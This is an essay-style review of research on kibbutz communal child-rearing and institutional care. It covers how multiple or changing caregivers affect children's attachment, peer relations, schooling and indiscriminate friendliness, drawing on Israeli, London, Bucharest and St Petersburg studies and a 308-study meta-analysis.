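In the studies that Aviezer and colleagues reviewed in 1994, kibbutz infants sought out particular companions by the end of their first year, especially those who shared their room or whose parents were close to their own. Two-year-olds talked about "we" and "ours" and defended members of their group against other groups. These findings contradict many psychologists, who doubted that babies could benefit from one another's company. They expected toddlers to compete for the adults' love, and Jean Piaget thought young children too self-centred to communicate properly.

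In 1992 Ross and her colleagues published a study of two kibbutz groups of toddlers averaging 20 months old. Each toddler behaved differently with different partners, and the partners adjusted in return, so pairs developed their own lasting mix of friendliness and conflict. When two toddlers quarrelled, a third sometimes stepped in to mediate, console the loser or scold the offender. These interventions seemed to follow some idea of who was in the right, but the outcome depended more on who had allies than on who had the better claim.

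Rosenthal found that kibbutz toddlers were more likely to have friendly exchanges with their peers than toddlers cared for in Israeli day-care centres or by childminders. Levy-Shiff and Hoffman found that kibbutz children coordinated their play more often than urban nursery children, competed less and fought less over toys. But they were less emotionally involved with one another and more verbally aggressive. When they were not playing with others, they spent more time alone or with a caregiver and less time watching the other children.

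Adults encouraged at least some of this behaviour. Metaplot told interviewers they urged children to share and help, and Harel saw toddlers using rules their caregivers had taught them. The adults broadly agreed on these values, so a child who grabbed a toy could expect much the same reaction from whoever was on duty. Kibbutz day care also had smaller groups and better-trained staff than the centres. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a stable peer group from that of good, consistent supervision.

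The emotional distance is harder to explain. Aviezer and colleagues suggest that it came from insecure attachment, which was more common among infants who slept communally. Other researchers attributed it to the group itself, because people who have to live with the same few others all day, every day may keep some feelings private to protect themselves. Some kibbutz children spent their days in the group but slept at home. If communal sleeping caused the distance, these children should have been closer to their friends than communal sleepers were, but if daytime group life caused it, they should have been just as reserved.

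Nobody seems to have run exactly this test. The closest is a 1979 study by Laikin and colleagues, who found more mature social interaction in toddler groups that slept at home than in groups that slept communally. This slightly favours the first explanation, but mature interaction is not the same as emotional closeness, and the home sleepers may have had more practice interacting with parents and siblings.

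### Early observers and Rabin's follow-up

The American anthropologist Melford Spiro and the psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim wrote the best-known early accounts of kibbutz children. Spiro, who published in 1958, thought the children often felt rejected by their caregivers and faced aggression from their peers, and that this made them introverted and guarded, both with outsiders and with members of their own kibbutz. Still, he did not think they resembled the deprived children raised in institutions.

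Bettelheim's *The Children of the Dream* (1969) predicted that having many caregivers would make children somewhat distrustful, but that the constant presence of other children would spare them the fear of being left alone. He described the adolescents as emotionally flat and attributed this to a childhood without very strong positive or negative feelings. Both men nevertheless concluded that kibbutz children generally grew into capable adults.

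Their evidence was poor. Aviezer and colleagues note that many early observations were unsystematic and some were second-hand. The samples were often small and unrepresentative, with no control group, so an observer could not know whether teenagers in a nearby village would have seemed just as flat. If kibbutz adolescents were shy with outsiders, as Spiro reported, a visitor could also easily have mistaken shyness for a lack of feeling.

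In the 1950s the psychologist Albert Rabin used a better design, comparing kibbutz children with children from a moshav, a rural and partly cooperative village where children lived with their families. Kibbutz infants lagged somewhat in social and verbal development, but the ten-year-olds did not. Even the infants' lag is doubtful, because Kohen-Raz later tested a larger sample of kibbutz infants and found them level with Israeli infants from ordinary families.

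About 20 years after the original study, Rabin and Beit-Hallahmi interviewed the same people as adults. The kibbutz and moshav groups had similar levels of education and achievement, and were alike as husbands and wives and in how much they identified with their parents. There was some evidence that kibbutz-raised adults found it harder to form intimate friendships, the one notable difference between the groups.

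Studies of children had similar results. In 1980 Regev, Beit-Hallahmi and Sharabany found that schoolchildren who slept communally had less need for emotional intimacy, as measured by a test of family relationships. The results for adults are less consistent. Wiseman and Lieblich (1991) found that kibbutz-raised adults were as intimate with same-sex friends as city-raised adults were, while an earlier study found less intimacy between kibbutz-raised fathers and their daughters. Any lasting effect on closeness is small enough that a study of ordinary size could miss it.

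### Adolescents who moved home before six

None of this shows when the damage, if any, was done. Bowlby and the psychoanalysts would have expected the first years to matter most. Scharf's *A "natural experiment" in childrearing ecologies and adolescents' attachment and separation representations* (2001) provides a partial test. Its 131 participants, aged 16 to 18, belonged to four groups:

- adolescents from a city
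- kibbutz adolescents who had slept at home
- kibbutz adolescents who had slept communally
- kibbutz adolescents who had slept communally when small but moved home before the age of six

The adolescents took the Adult Attachment Interview and a test of how someone might react to various separations. The communal group had more interviews classified as insecure than the other groups and coped less well with the imagined separations. The group that had moved home early resembled the city adolescents and the kibbutz adolescents who had always slept at home.

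If a few years of communal sleeping had a permanent effect, the children who moved home early should have shown it too. The result suggests either that the effect faded once a child lived at home or that the later years in the children's house were the harmful ones. The groups averaged only about 33 people, so a modest lasting effect could have gone undetected. The kibbutzim that waited longest to bring their children home may also have differed in other ways.

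*Effects of Kibbutz communal upbringing in adulthood* (Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran, 2020) reports that Aviezer and Sagi followed kibbutz infants into early adolescence and found that communal sleepers who had been insecure with their mothers as infants were less emotionally mature and expressed a narrower range of emotions than those who had been secure. This comparison is within the communal group, so it does not show the average effect of communal sleeping. But it does suggest that an infant's relationship with its mother still mattered under communal sleeping, even though it had predicted nothing in kindergarten.

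### Adults who slept communally

Sharabany, Mayseless and colleagues (2001), in *Ecology, childhood experiences, and adult attachment styles of women in the kibbutz*, questioned 152 kibbutz-raised mothers of school-age children. One group had slept communally as children and were raising their own children that way. A second had slept communally but had their children sleep at home, and a third had slept at home, as did their children. The three groups did not differ in security, although the researchers had expected the third to be the most secure and the first the least. Nor did they differ in how available they remembered important people being when they were children. Women who remembered such people as available were more secure, regardless of where they had slept. This fits the view that the quality of a child's relationships matters more than the formal arrangement, although secure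 adults may also remember their childhoods more favourably.

Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran compared a much larger group, 735 adults who had slept communally and 450 who had not grown up on a kibbutz. All were at least 30 and filled in questionnaires on self-esteem, attachment and emotional intelligence, measured as how well people think they understand and handle emotions. On a five-point scale of comfort with closeness, the communal group averaged 3.40 and the others 3.53, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. With one person picked at random from each group, the one who had slept communally would score higher about 44 times in 100. The gap in emotional intelligence was about as small. The groups did not differ detectably in anxiety about relationships, avoidance or willingness to depend on others.

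The gap was much larger among people who were very anxious about relationships. In the most anxious fifth of the sample, kibbutz upbringing accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in closeness, compared with about 1 percent in the sample as a whole. People with very low self-esteem showed a similar pattern. Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran conclude that most children coped well with communal upbringing, but that a vulnerable minority did not and were still affected as adults.

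This is plausible, and it could explain why averages show so little while some former kibbutz children describe real suffering. But the study is weak evidence for it. Low self-esteem might result from a bad childhood rather than be a sign of prior vulnerability, and the researchers tested many subgroups. They recruited people through Facebook, including groups for adults raised on kibbutzim, and through participants' acquaintances. They argue that 735 people are enough to represent the roughly 60,000 surviving communal sleepers, but that holds only for a random sample. People who join groups about their kibbutz childhood may have unusually strong feelings about it, good or bad.

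Another problem is that the control group included no one who had grown up on a kibbutz but slept at home, so the small differences might come from kibbutz life in general rather than from sleeping away from home. The researchers excluded 78 such people.

### What former kibbutz children say

*A century of childhood, parenting, and family life in the kibbutz*, a 2010 review of research, memoirs and fiction, reports that objective studies find negligible differences between kibbutz children and others, while interviews and clinical cases describe deep scars that last into adulthood, especially in women. Memoirs tend to present kibbutz childhood as heroic and amusing, while novels tend to present it as painful.

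The best-known accusation against communal child-rearing came from Nachshon Goltz, who grew up on Kibbutz Ruhama and told the newspaper Haaretz in 2000 that it had been a "cruel psychological experiment". *From Kibbutz to Perth* (Burla, 2025) reports that his allegations led to a claim against the Israeli state. A judge dismissed it, partly out of concern that everyone who had been to boarding school might also sue. Goltz recalls spending three or four hours a day with his parents, whom he called by their first names. He says that only two or three of the 18 children in his year group live on the kibbutz today, and that the rest left because they did not want to raise their own children the same way.

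For a Hebrew study of communal sleeping and emotional restraint, Palti (2016) interviewed 30 people who had grown up on kibbutzim, four of whom had slept at home. Many described bedtime as a public event, with several sets of parents saying goodnight in the same room at once and little chance for private affection. One man remembered that some parents stayed to tell stories but his left quickly, and then the children were alone. On some kibbutzim of the most ideological movement, children said goodbye at their parents' home and a metapelet put them to bed. Shmuel Golan, a leading educator in that movement, explained this arrangement by saying that children cried in distress at parting.

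These memories are valuable because they include details that questionnaires would not have turned up. They are less useful for judging how common the harm was, since Palti found her interviewees through other interviewees. She also stresses that people see their childhood in light of what they have learned since. A study she cites, by the anthropologist Tama Halfin, found that women who had slept communally sometimes described a happy kibbutz childhood and sometimes, in the language of psychology, a miserable one. Both accounts may have been sincere, but a mother who now puts her own child to bed at home may come to see as neglect what she once took for granted.

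Testimony and surveys also provide evidence about different things. Sharabany and colleagues found no difference in the women's own security, yet the women judged communal sleeping negatively. A practice can make children unhappy at night for years without preventing them from loving and trusting people as adults.

### Marriage and cooperation

Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that adults who had grown up in the same age group rarely married each other. Aviezer and colleagues attribute this to peers seeing one another more as siblings. Anthropologists often cite the finding in support of Edvard Westermarck's idea that children who live closely together lose sexual interest in each other later.

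Marriages within a peer group may be rare partly because the group contains so few potential partners. A toddler group of 12 has about six children of the other sex, and a young adult meets far more people than that in the army alone, so few would marry within the group even without any aversion. Showing an aversion would require finding fewer such marriages than the number of available partners predicts. The finding fits other evidence that peers formed strong, family-like bonds. It does not show that kibbutz children couldn't form intimate relationships, because they married people from outside the group, and Rabin and Beit-Hallahmi found them much like moshav-raised adults as spouses.

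The founders had wanted people who would put the common good first, a broader aim than loyalty to an age group. In field experiments, the economist Bradley Ruffle and the anthropologist Richard Sosis tested how willing kibbutz members were to cooperate with anonymous partners. Members cooperated more with other kibbutz members than with city residents (Ruffle and Sosis, 2006, *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias*). When their partners came from the city, they cooperated exactly as much as city residents did.

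Even their greater cooperation with each other probably had little to do with the children's house. Ruffle and Sosis attribute it largely to self-selection, because cooperative people are more likely to join a kibbutz or stay on one. Children born on a kibbutz can leave as adults, so if the selfish ones leave and the generous ones stay, the members will be generous whether or not their upbringing made them so.

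*Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Sosis and Ruffle, 2004) found that members of religious kibbutzim cooperated more than members of secular ones. The most cooperative people in the sample were religious men who prayed together three times a day. Selection could explain part of this, since devout men choose to attend. But the result suggests that adults' habits and beliefs may matter at least as much for cooperation as their care as infants.

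So there is little sign that sharing toys at two led to generosity towards strangers at forty. But the nursery studies and the experiments measured very different behaviour. Someone may help neighbours all his life and still keep the money in an economic game with a stranger.

### What changed when the houses closed

School records allow a much larger test of communal upbringing. In *The Nature versus Nurture Debate and the Direct Effect of Parental Influence* (Ebenstein, Gould and colleagues, 2019), a discussion paper from Tel Aviv University, four economists examined 36,369 children born on kibbutzim between 1974 and 1993. They asked 264 kibbutzim when their children's houses had closed and linked the answers to government records on exams and parents' schooling.

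Kibbutzim closed their children's houses at different times. Among kibbutzim that had ever had one, nearly 80 percent of children born in 1975 started life in a children's house, compared with 25 percent of those born in 1985 and almost none by 1991. Many of the last houses closed because of the Gulf War, when Iraq was firing Scud missiles at Israel and parents feared that one would hit a children's house. In 1991 alone, 14 percent of kibbutzim closed theirs. Palti writes that, in the most ideological movement, mothers took their children to their own rooms or to shelters without waiting for the education committee, and the children did not return to the children's houses after the war.

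Ebenstein and colleagues compared children born on the same kibbutz before and after its children's house closed, and adjusted for changes that affected all kibbutz children born in a given year. Comparing children within a kibbutz removes the effect of any lasting difference between kibbutzim, such as one being richer or more socialist than another. Their main outcome was whether a child qualified for higher education, and 67 percent did.

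On average, the children's house made no detectable difference to the chance of qualifying. The estimated effect is an increase of 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.3 to +2.2, which rules out a large average effect in either direction.

The average conceals opposite effects on different families. When the economists allowed the effect of the house to vary with the parents' education, they obtained this equation:

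effect of the house = 0.1617 − 0.0058 × father's years of schooling − 0.0057 × mother's years of schooling

For a child whose parents each had 10 years of schooling, the house raised the chance of qualifying by about 4.7 percentage points (0.1617 − 0.058 − 0.057 = 0.0467). With 14 years each, close to the kibbutz average, the effect was about zero. With 16 years each, the house lowered the chance by about 2.2 points (−0.0223).

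The most natural interpretation is that children in the house all received much the same care, whoever their parents were. This benefited children who would have had less help with learning at home and held back those who would have had more. The effect of losing time with a parent therefore depended on what the parent would have done with that time and what the metapelet did instead.

Gilboa (2004), in *Kibbutz Education*, found part of the same pattern by comparing kibbutz children with city children. Kibbutz children's grades were a quarter of a standard deviation higher when their parents had 12 years of schooling or less, but no different when their parents had more. Kibbutzim also spent equally on every child's education, so the advantage over city children could come from money as well as from the care. Ebenstein and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the care because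 they compared kibbutz children with one another.

### Less like their parents, more like their peers

If the house reduced parents' influence, something else may have taken its place. Ebenstein and colleagues tested this by predicting each child's chance of qualifying from two things at once. One was the parents' combined years of schooling. The other was the share of other children who qualified among those born on the same kibbutz within the same three-year period. The coefficients were as follows:

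| | No children's house | Children's house |
|---|---|---|
| **Boys** | | |
| Parents' schooling | 0.0175 | 0.0112 |
| Peers' qualification rate | 0.307 | 0.426 |
| **Girls** | | |
| Parents' schooling | 0.0156 | 0.0085 |
| Peers' qualification rate | 0.262 | 0.365 |

For a boy who lived at home, each extra year of parental schooling went with a 1.75-point higher chance of qualifying. For a boy in a children's house, it was only 1.12 points. If the share of his peers who qualified was 10 points higher, his own chance was 3.1 points higher at home and 4.3 points higher in a children's house. Girls showed the same shift. (One sentence in the paper states the result the wrong way round, but the figures are clear.)

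The weaker resemblance to parents is fairly secure, but the stronger resemblance to peers is less certain. The two peer coefficients differ by about 1.6 standard errors for both boys and girls. Neither difference would pass the usual test of significance alone, though together they are more convincing.

Children can also resemble their peers without having learned from them. Children of the same age on the same kibbutz shared teachers and often a metapelet. Ebenstein and colleagues acknowledge that a good metapelet could raise a whole group's results, which would look like peer influence. This particular comparison also did not adjust for lasting differences between kibbutzim, so a good local school would have the same effect. Direct peer influence is still plausible. In a 1978 questionnaire study described by Sidi and Aisenberg Shafran, kibbutz children reported less autonomy and separation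 from their peers than city children did.

Another objection is that the stronger link between parents and children after the closures may come partly from money rather than from time together. During the same decades, many kibbutzim began to give up equal pay. A child born in 1990 took the final school exams in the late 2000s, when educated parents on some kibbutzim could earn more than their neighbours and spend the extra money on their children. Children born earlier were more likely to have lived in a children's house and were less exposed to this inequality. Adjusting for birth year removes changes in the average child's chances, but not a general rise in the advantage of having educated parents.

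The economists offer three replies to doubts about the timing of the closures. Neither a kibbutz's wealth nor its parents' education predicted when its children's house closed. A community's values are also unlikely to have changed as suddenly as its sleeping arrangements. And where the war forced the closure, local preferences mattered less. Those wartime closures would be an especially good test, but the economists do not report separate results for the kibbutzim that closed their houses in 1991.

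They also report that the link with parents' schooling weakened the longer a child had spent in the house. Each extra year of parental schooling raised the chance of qualifying by about 1.5 points for children who had always lived at home and about 1.0 for those who had spent 12 years or more in a house. This is weaker evidence that time with parents was responsible than it looks, because the simple comparison of children born before and after closure also shows a drop of about a third. Children who had ever lived in a house had spent only about seven years there on average, so if the effect built up steadily with each year, the drop should have been smaller in that mixed group than among those who stayed for 12 years or more.

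There is more direct evidence that having children sleep at home changed how parents behaved. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* (2000) surveyed 40 kibbutz fathers and found that those whose children slept at home were more involved with them and more satisfied with fatherhood. Only seven fathers preferred communal sleeping, and all of them were over 50. Younger men may have wanted to be more involved anyway, so the sleeping arrangements were probably not the only cause.

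### Schooling and values

These exam results are only weak evidence of whether children took on their parents' values, because parents affect schooling through genes, vocabulary and help with homework as well as through their beliefs. A daughter may inherit her father's talent for mathematics but reject his socialism, or the reverse.

Weaker resemblance to parents in exam results does not mean that children in the houses were any worse at learning the values of the adults around them. A coefficient for parental influence measures whether differences among parents reappear among their children. The economists could measure the influence of parents' schooling because kibbutz parents differed a good deal in it, but parents differed much less in whether they thought children should share. If every parent and every metapelet teaches sharing, all the children may learn it thoroughly, and the coefficient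 for parents will still be zero because there are no differences to pass on.

Richman's 1990 study of kibbutz kindergartens, described by Aviezer and colleagues, comes closer to measuring values directly. Children helped others more if their parents and caregivers (metaplot) had been born on a kibbutz, and shared more if their caregivers had been. Both parents and paid caregivers seem to have passed on expectations about helping and sharing more effectively if they had grown up with them than if they had adopted them as adults.

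## Nurseries and orphanages staffed in shifts

Kibbutz children went home to the same parents every afternoon, even when the night watch changed. Children in residential nurseries and orphanages usually have no such constant caregiver, so the effects of changing caregivers should be easier to see in them. But these effects are hard to separate from those of other deprivation, because most orphanages have also had too few staff, and in some the children lived with hunger and dirt. The most informative studies come from nurseries that looked after children well in most other ways, and from orphanages that changed their staffing but not their food or buildings.

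### Fifty caregivers in London

In the 1960s the British psychologist Barbara Tizard began to follow 65 children who had entered residential nurseries in London at or soon after birth. Her book *Adoption* (1977) describes the nurseries as having generous staffing, good buildings and plenty to keep a child busy, but poor continuity of care. Student nurses had to stay for three years but often moved from one group of children to another. Jill Hodges and Tizard later counted everyone who had looked after a child for at least a week, and found an average of 24 people by the age of two and 50 by the age of four.

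The nurseries also discouraged close relationships between nurses and children. Institutions often do this to spare children the pain of a later separation, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a systematic review. Some of the London nurseries softened the rule by giving a child a "special nurse".

The rule makes the study harder to interpret. A nurse who believes she should keep her distance may feed, change and talk to a child competently for three years without forming a close bond with him. The London children had both high turnover and caregivers who held back, so comparing them with children raised at home cannot separate the effects of the two.

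At two, the nursery children were slightly behind in intellectual development, and they were shy and clingy. Otherwise they resembled a control group of London children living with their families. Over the next two years, 24 of the 65 went to adoptive parents and 15 returned to their own families. When Tizard and her colleague Judith Rees assessed the remaining 26 at age four, the children fell into three groups of similar size, as Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005) recount in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*:

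- Eight were withdrawn and unresponsive, with no sign of preferring one adult to another.
- Ten sought attention from near-strangers as readily as from the staff they knew.
- Eight had managed to become attached to a particular caregiver.

By then the nursery children were no longer behind intellectually. Good toys and conversation with whoever was on duty seem to have been enough for normal intelligence, but not for normal relationships. Almost a third of the children had become attached to someone despite the turnover and the policy.

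### Adopted children and children who went home

Tizard's study is best known for its findings on the children who left. At four and a half, the adopted children had an average IQ of 115 and those restored to their families an average of 100, though the two groups had started at the same level. The adopted children were cooperative, while two thirds of the restored children refused at least one test. Both groups had lost their earlier shyness and were unusually friendly with adults. The restored children were clingier and clearly preferred their own mothers, whereas the adopted children were affectionate with strangers too.

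At eight, the adopted children had an average IQ of 115 and the restored children 103. Teachers found both groups more troublesome than their classmates, and about half sought more attention from teachers and strangers than other children did. The restored children had fewer friends than the adopted ones. Two thirds of the restored children had seen a doctor or psychiatrist about their behaviour, more than four times the rate among the adopted children. Over the whole study, about 80 percent of the adoptive parents felt that they and the child were attached to each other, compared with seven of 13 parents of restored children. With so few restored families, that gap could be due to chance, but the adopted children also did better on most of the other measures.

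Tizard thought that the time parents had for the child mattered most. The adoptive parents played with their children more than parents in the London control group did, and the parents of the restored children played with theirs less. Many of the restored children went back suddenly, after years of indecision, to a home with younger children or a new stepfather. Some of their parents felt guilty that they could not love them the way they loved their other children.

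There is little sign that the adoptive parents picked the easier children. Only two former special nurses had specially chosen the children they adopted, and many of the other children had waited to be adopted because an agency saw some "imperfection" in them or a gap in their history. But the adoptive families were mostly middle class, so the comparison shows that a good home helps without showing which part of it helps.

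Hodges and Tizard saw the children again at 16. Most of the adopted adolescents got on about as well with their parents as those who had never been in care, while those returned to their birth families often had poor relationships at home. Outside the family, both groups still sought adults' attention more than their peers did, had more trouble with people their own age and had fewer close friends.

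Reviewers have interpreted these results differently. According to *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, Hodges and Tizard found that most of the children continued to have seriously disturbed attachments. This is harsher than Hodges and Tizard's own conclusion and does not fit the adopted adolescents, whose ties to their parents were mostly sound. About four years of changing nurses did not destroy the children's ability to love new parents, but they still related differently to everyone else.

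The nursery children's trouble with peers is surprising, since they had always been around other children. Tizard wondered whether the staff had taught them to look to adults rather than to one another. Kibbutz caregivers, by contrast, urged toddlers to share and help, and kept the same children together for years.

### Seventeen caregivers a week or four

Institutions can change their rosters, which allows a more direct test. In 1999 Anna Smyke, Charles Zeanah and a colleague studied a large institution in Bucharest that had set up a pilot unit to give children fewer caregivers. Over a week, 17 people looked after a given child in the standard unit, and four did in the pilot unit. The study, published in 2002, compared 32 toddlers from the standard unit with 29 from the pilot unit and 33 who lived at home and went to day care.

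The researchers interviewed caregivers about two kinds of disturbance, which correspond to the first two groups of London children. Signs of the withdrawn kind include not seeking comfort when upset and not responding to it. Signs of the indiscriminate kind include approaching strangers without hesitation and willingly going off with them. Children in the standard unit showed significantly more signs of both kinds than children in the pilot unit.

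A week has 21 eight-hour shifts. If one caregiver is on duty at a time, each of 17 caregivers spends little more than one shift a week with a given child, whereas each of four spends about five, an ordinary working week. The pilot unit therefore had fewer caregivers, and each saw the child more often. They were probably also more responsive, because a woman who sees the same toddlers five days a week learns to tell whether one is crying from hunger or fright.

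Since both units belonged to the same institution, poverty or the reasons for admission are unlikely to explain much of the difference. But there was only one unit of each kind, and an unusually kind head nurse in the pilot unit would have had the same effect on the figures. The evidence also came from the caregivers' own reports, and a woman who was one of 17 caregivers may not have noticed that a child preferred someone else. She would then have reported no preference, making the standard unit look somewhat worse than it was.

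Zeanah and colleagues followed this up in all of Bucharest's institutions for young children, observing the children as well as questioning staff. They tested 95 institutionalized children aged 12 to 30 months in the Strange Situation, each with the caregiver whom staff considered the child's favourite. They also tested 50 children who lived at home, each with their mother. All the caregivers wore ordinary clothes so that the raters could not tell the groups apart.

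| Classification | Institution (95 children) | Home (50 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 19% | 74% |
| Avoidant | 3% | 4% |
| Resistant | 0% | 0% |
| Disorganized | 65% | 22% |
| Unclassifiable | 13% | 0% |

The difference is probably larger than these figures show. The Strange Situation is used to grade the quality of an attachment that is assumed to exist, so the raters also scored each child from 1 (no attachment behaviour) to 5 (a clear pattern, secure or not). Every child who lived at home scored 5. Only three of the 95 in institutions did, and 14 of the 18 classified as secure scored 3 or less. A child who settles when a familiar nurse returns may not have much of a tie to her.

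Kibbutz infants who slept communally had a different problem. They were often insecurely attached to their mothers, but the attachment was resistant, which requires a particular person to cling to and be angry with. In Bucharest, no child in either group showed resistant attachment, and many in the institutions had barely begun to prefer any one person.

The researchers also filmed each child with their favourite caregiver for an hour and a half and rated the quality of her care. Children who received better care had more developed attachments, even after adjusting for mental development, general competence and the amount of interaction. Each extra point on the care scale raised the odds of an organized attachment by about 30 percent. Children who received better care were also less withdrawn (a correlation of −.32), but the correlation between quality of care and indiscriminate behaviour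 was only −.14, which could be due to chance.

The smaller roster had reduced both withdrawn and indiscriminate behaviour, but these results do not establish that poor responsiveness causes the first and turnover the second. With 95 children, a correlation of −.14 is compatible with anything from about −.33 to +.06, so responsiveness may be linked to indiscriminate behaviour as strongly as to withdrawal. The study also rated only one caregiver per child and did not compare children with more and fewer caregivers.

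A Greek study by Vorria and colleagues, which Zeanah and colleagues discuss, gives some reason to doubt that more staff would be enough. The Greek institution was better staffed than the Romanian ones, with one caregiver for every four to six infants against about one to 12, yet 66 percent of its infants were classified as disorganized. A caregiver's sensitivity during 20 minutes of play with an infant did not predict whether the infant was secure. Different teams in different countries may classify infants differently, and even the Greek comparison group from ordinary homes had an unusual mix of classifications.

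### Training the staff or changing the roster

The orphanages of St Petersburg, called baby homes, took children from birth to about four. They fed the children and kept them physically safe. Caregivers worked long shifts followed by days off, and children moved to a new group as they grew, so a child could have 50 or more caregivers before the age of two. Often, none of the caregivers a child saw on a given day had been there the day before or would be there the next day. The caregivers said little to the children beyond what feeding and washing required, and rarely went to a crying child.

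A Russian and American group, the St Petersburg–USA Orphanage Research Team, tried to change this in three homes and published the main results in 2008. The opening chapter of its monograph, *Theoretical, Empirical, and Practical Rationale*, takes from attachment theory the idea that a young child needs a few warm, responsive adults who are relatively stable in his life. The team gave different parts of this to different homes:

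| Home | Training in warm, responsive care | Smaller groups and stable caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No |
| Third | No | No |

The training taught staff to treat the children more as parents would. In the first home, the managers also made the groups smaller, mixed children of different ages and stopped moving them up from group to group. According to Disabled World, they cut the number of caregivers each child dealt with, so that the same one or two were regularly there.

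Children in the first home gained most, and those in the second improved less. Among children without disabilities in the first home, the average developmental quotient (100 is typical for a child's age) rose from 57 to 92. *Institutionalisation and deinstitutionalisation of children 1*, a review by van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2020) for a Lancet commission, reports that the benefits in the first home covered growth, thinking and social behaviour, and lasted after families had adopted the children. Children grew better even though their diet had not been changed.

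Comparing the second home with the third gives the effect of training alone. The more relevant comparison here is between the first and second homes, which gives the effect of adding the new staffing to training. Caregivers in both homes had learned the same methods, but those with stable groups did more good with them. An obvious reason is that caregivers find it hard to follow advice about responding to a child's signals when they have never met the child.

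However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of turnover. The first home changed group size, age mix and staff continuity at once, and a caregiver with six children can respond faster than one with 12, even if she soon leaves. No home got stable caregivers without training, so the results do not show whether a better roster would have helped children whose caregivers still ignored their crying. The Bucharest pilot unit is the closest example of that condition, and its smaller roster did seem to help.

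The team also chose which home got which treatment instead of assigning them at random, and three homes are too few for random assignment to have balanced the differences between them. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues warn that existing differences may have influenced the results. But the gains in the first home were large, and an existing difference in the children or the management would also have to be large to explain them. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about which of the changes caused the gains.

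The studies in the two cities did not test whether caregivers agreed on how to treat the children. The St Petersburg training may have increased agreement, since staff who take the same course are more likely to handle a tantrum in the same way. Smaller rosters may also have increased it, since four caregivers have fewer differing approaches than 17. Greater agreement could account for some of the benefit that researchers credit to stability.

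### Children who will go to anyone

Accounts of children who are too friendly with strangers are older than any of these studies. In *Infants Without Families*, Freud and Burlingham (1944) described how a child in Britain's wartime nurseries would run up to visitors who were complete strangers and show off his shoes or some other piece of clothing.

Researchers call this indiscriminate friendliness. The child approaches, touches or goes off with an unknown adult as readily as with one he knows, and does not check back with his caregiver as most toddlers would. Ordinary toddlers do some of this too. In Bucharest, children in institutions averaged 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and children living at home averaged 1.4, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The groups differed almost twice as much in withdrawal.

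Psychiatrists based the diagnosis of attachment disorder on the two patterns. Kay, Green and Sharma (2016), in *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood*, trace the original criteria partly to Tizard and Rees, whose withdrawn and indiscriminate groups together had 18 children. They consider the diagnosis one of the least well-supported in psychiatry. The American diagnostic manual used to treat the patterns as two types of one disorder, but its fifth edition separates them. *Functional connectivity of youth in family-like residential care in Japan* traces the present definitions to studies of severely deprived institutions in Romania.

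The original explanation was that an indiscriminate child has no attachment. A toddler is wary of strangers partly because he has someone better to go to, and a child for whom all adults are interchangeable has no reason to be choosy. Some of the evidence fits. O'Connor and colleagues' British study of children adopted from Romania found that 73 percent of the highly indiscriminate children had very unusual attachment patterns with their adoptive parents. According to van IJzendoorn and colleagues, children who are a caregiver's favourite, or who have a preferred caregiver, are less indiscriminate than others in the same institution. In Portugal, this held even after researchers controlled for risks before birth and in the child's original family. But a cheerful or pretty child may be both easier to love and better behaved, so the caregiver's affection may not be the cause.

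Indiscriminate friendliness often persists after a child forms an attachment, which suggests that lacking one is not the whole explanation. Chisholm followed children whom Canadian families had adopted from Romanian orphanages, and found that their attachment to their new mothers became more secure between about one and three years after adoption. Among those adopted after eight months of age, the indiscriminate friendliness stayed just as strong. Tizard's adopted children were likewise still over-friendly at eight, when most had good relationships with their parents. And nearly three quarters of the British adoptees with unusual attachments were not highly indiscriminate.

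The explanation may still hold if it includes a time limit. Perhaps an infant learns to tell his own people from strangers only while forming his first attachment, and a child who forms it late can love his parents without ever acquiring the usual reserve toward strangers. This would explain why neglect that begins after a child has formed an attachment does not seem to produce the same friendliness toward strangers. It also implies that the friendliness will last, but the evidence is mixed. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* cites studies in which it persisted after children moved to families and a more recent one in which both it and withdrawal declined.

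Others see the behaviour as a sensible response to the nursery. When adults come and go and none is responsible for a particular child, being friendly to whoever walks in is a good way for a child to get picked up. This fits the London study, where the nursery children were shy with strangers at two and became friendly only later, as they would if they had to learn the habit. It also explains why the friendliness could outlast the nursery, since most adults elsewhere are nice to a friendly child too. But this account could explain almost any result. If the friendliness faded after adoption, one could say that the child no longer needed it.

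Another possibility is that these children have trouble restraining themselves in general. *Does the type of care matter* compared children in institutions with children in foster families who had similar genetic and early risks. Those in institutions were more inattentive and overactive, and a significant minority of them were also markedly unselective in their relationships. A child who cannot wait his turn in class may also be unable to stop himself from climbing onto a visitor's lap. The friendliness would then be part of a wider problem, but this doesn't explain what in the institution caused that problem.

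These explanations can all be partly true, and the Bucharest roster does not help to choose between them. Cutting the number of caregivers from 17 to four gives a child someone to become attached to early on, but it also leaves fewer passing adults to charm. The friendliness persists after adoption, which counts most clearly against the idea that it is only a sign of a missing attachment.

### Three hundred studies together

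There are only a few small studies of staffing, but many of institutions as a whole. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues combined 308 studies from more than 60 countries, covering over 100,000 children, about half of whom lived or had lived in institutions. They left out therapeutic and secure units. The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. The middle column compares institutionalized children with others, and the last column shows the improvement between the first and last assessments after children had left.

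| | Deficit in institutions | Recovery after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Head size | 1.44 | 0.97 |
| Height and weight | 1.18 | 1.05 |
| Cognition | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention | 0.50 | Too few studies |
| Social and emotional development | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Physical health | 0.29 | Too few studies |

An effect of 1.18 means that if one picked a child at random from each group, the institutionalized child would be smaller about 80 times in 100. The effect for social and emotional development was 0.32, which means the institutionalized child would do worse only about 59 times in 100.

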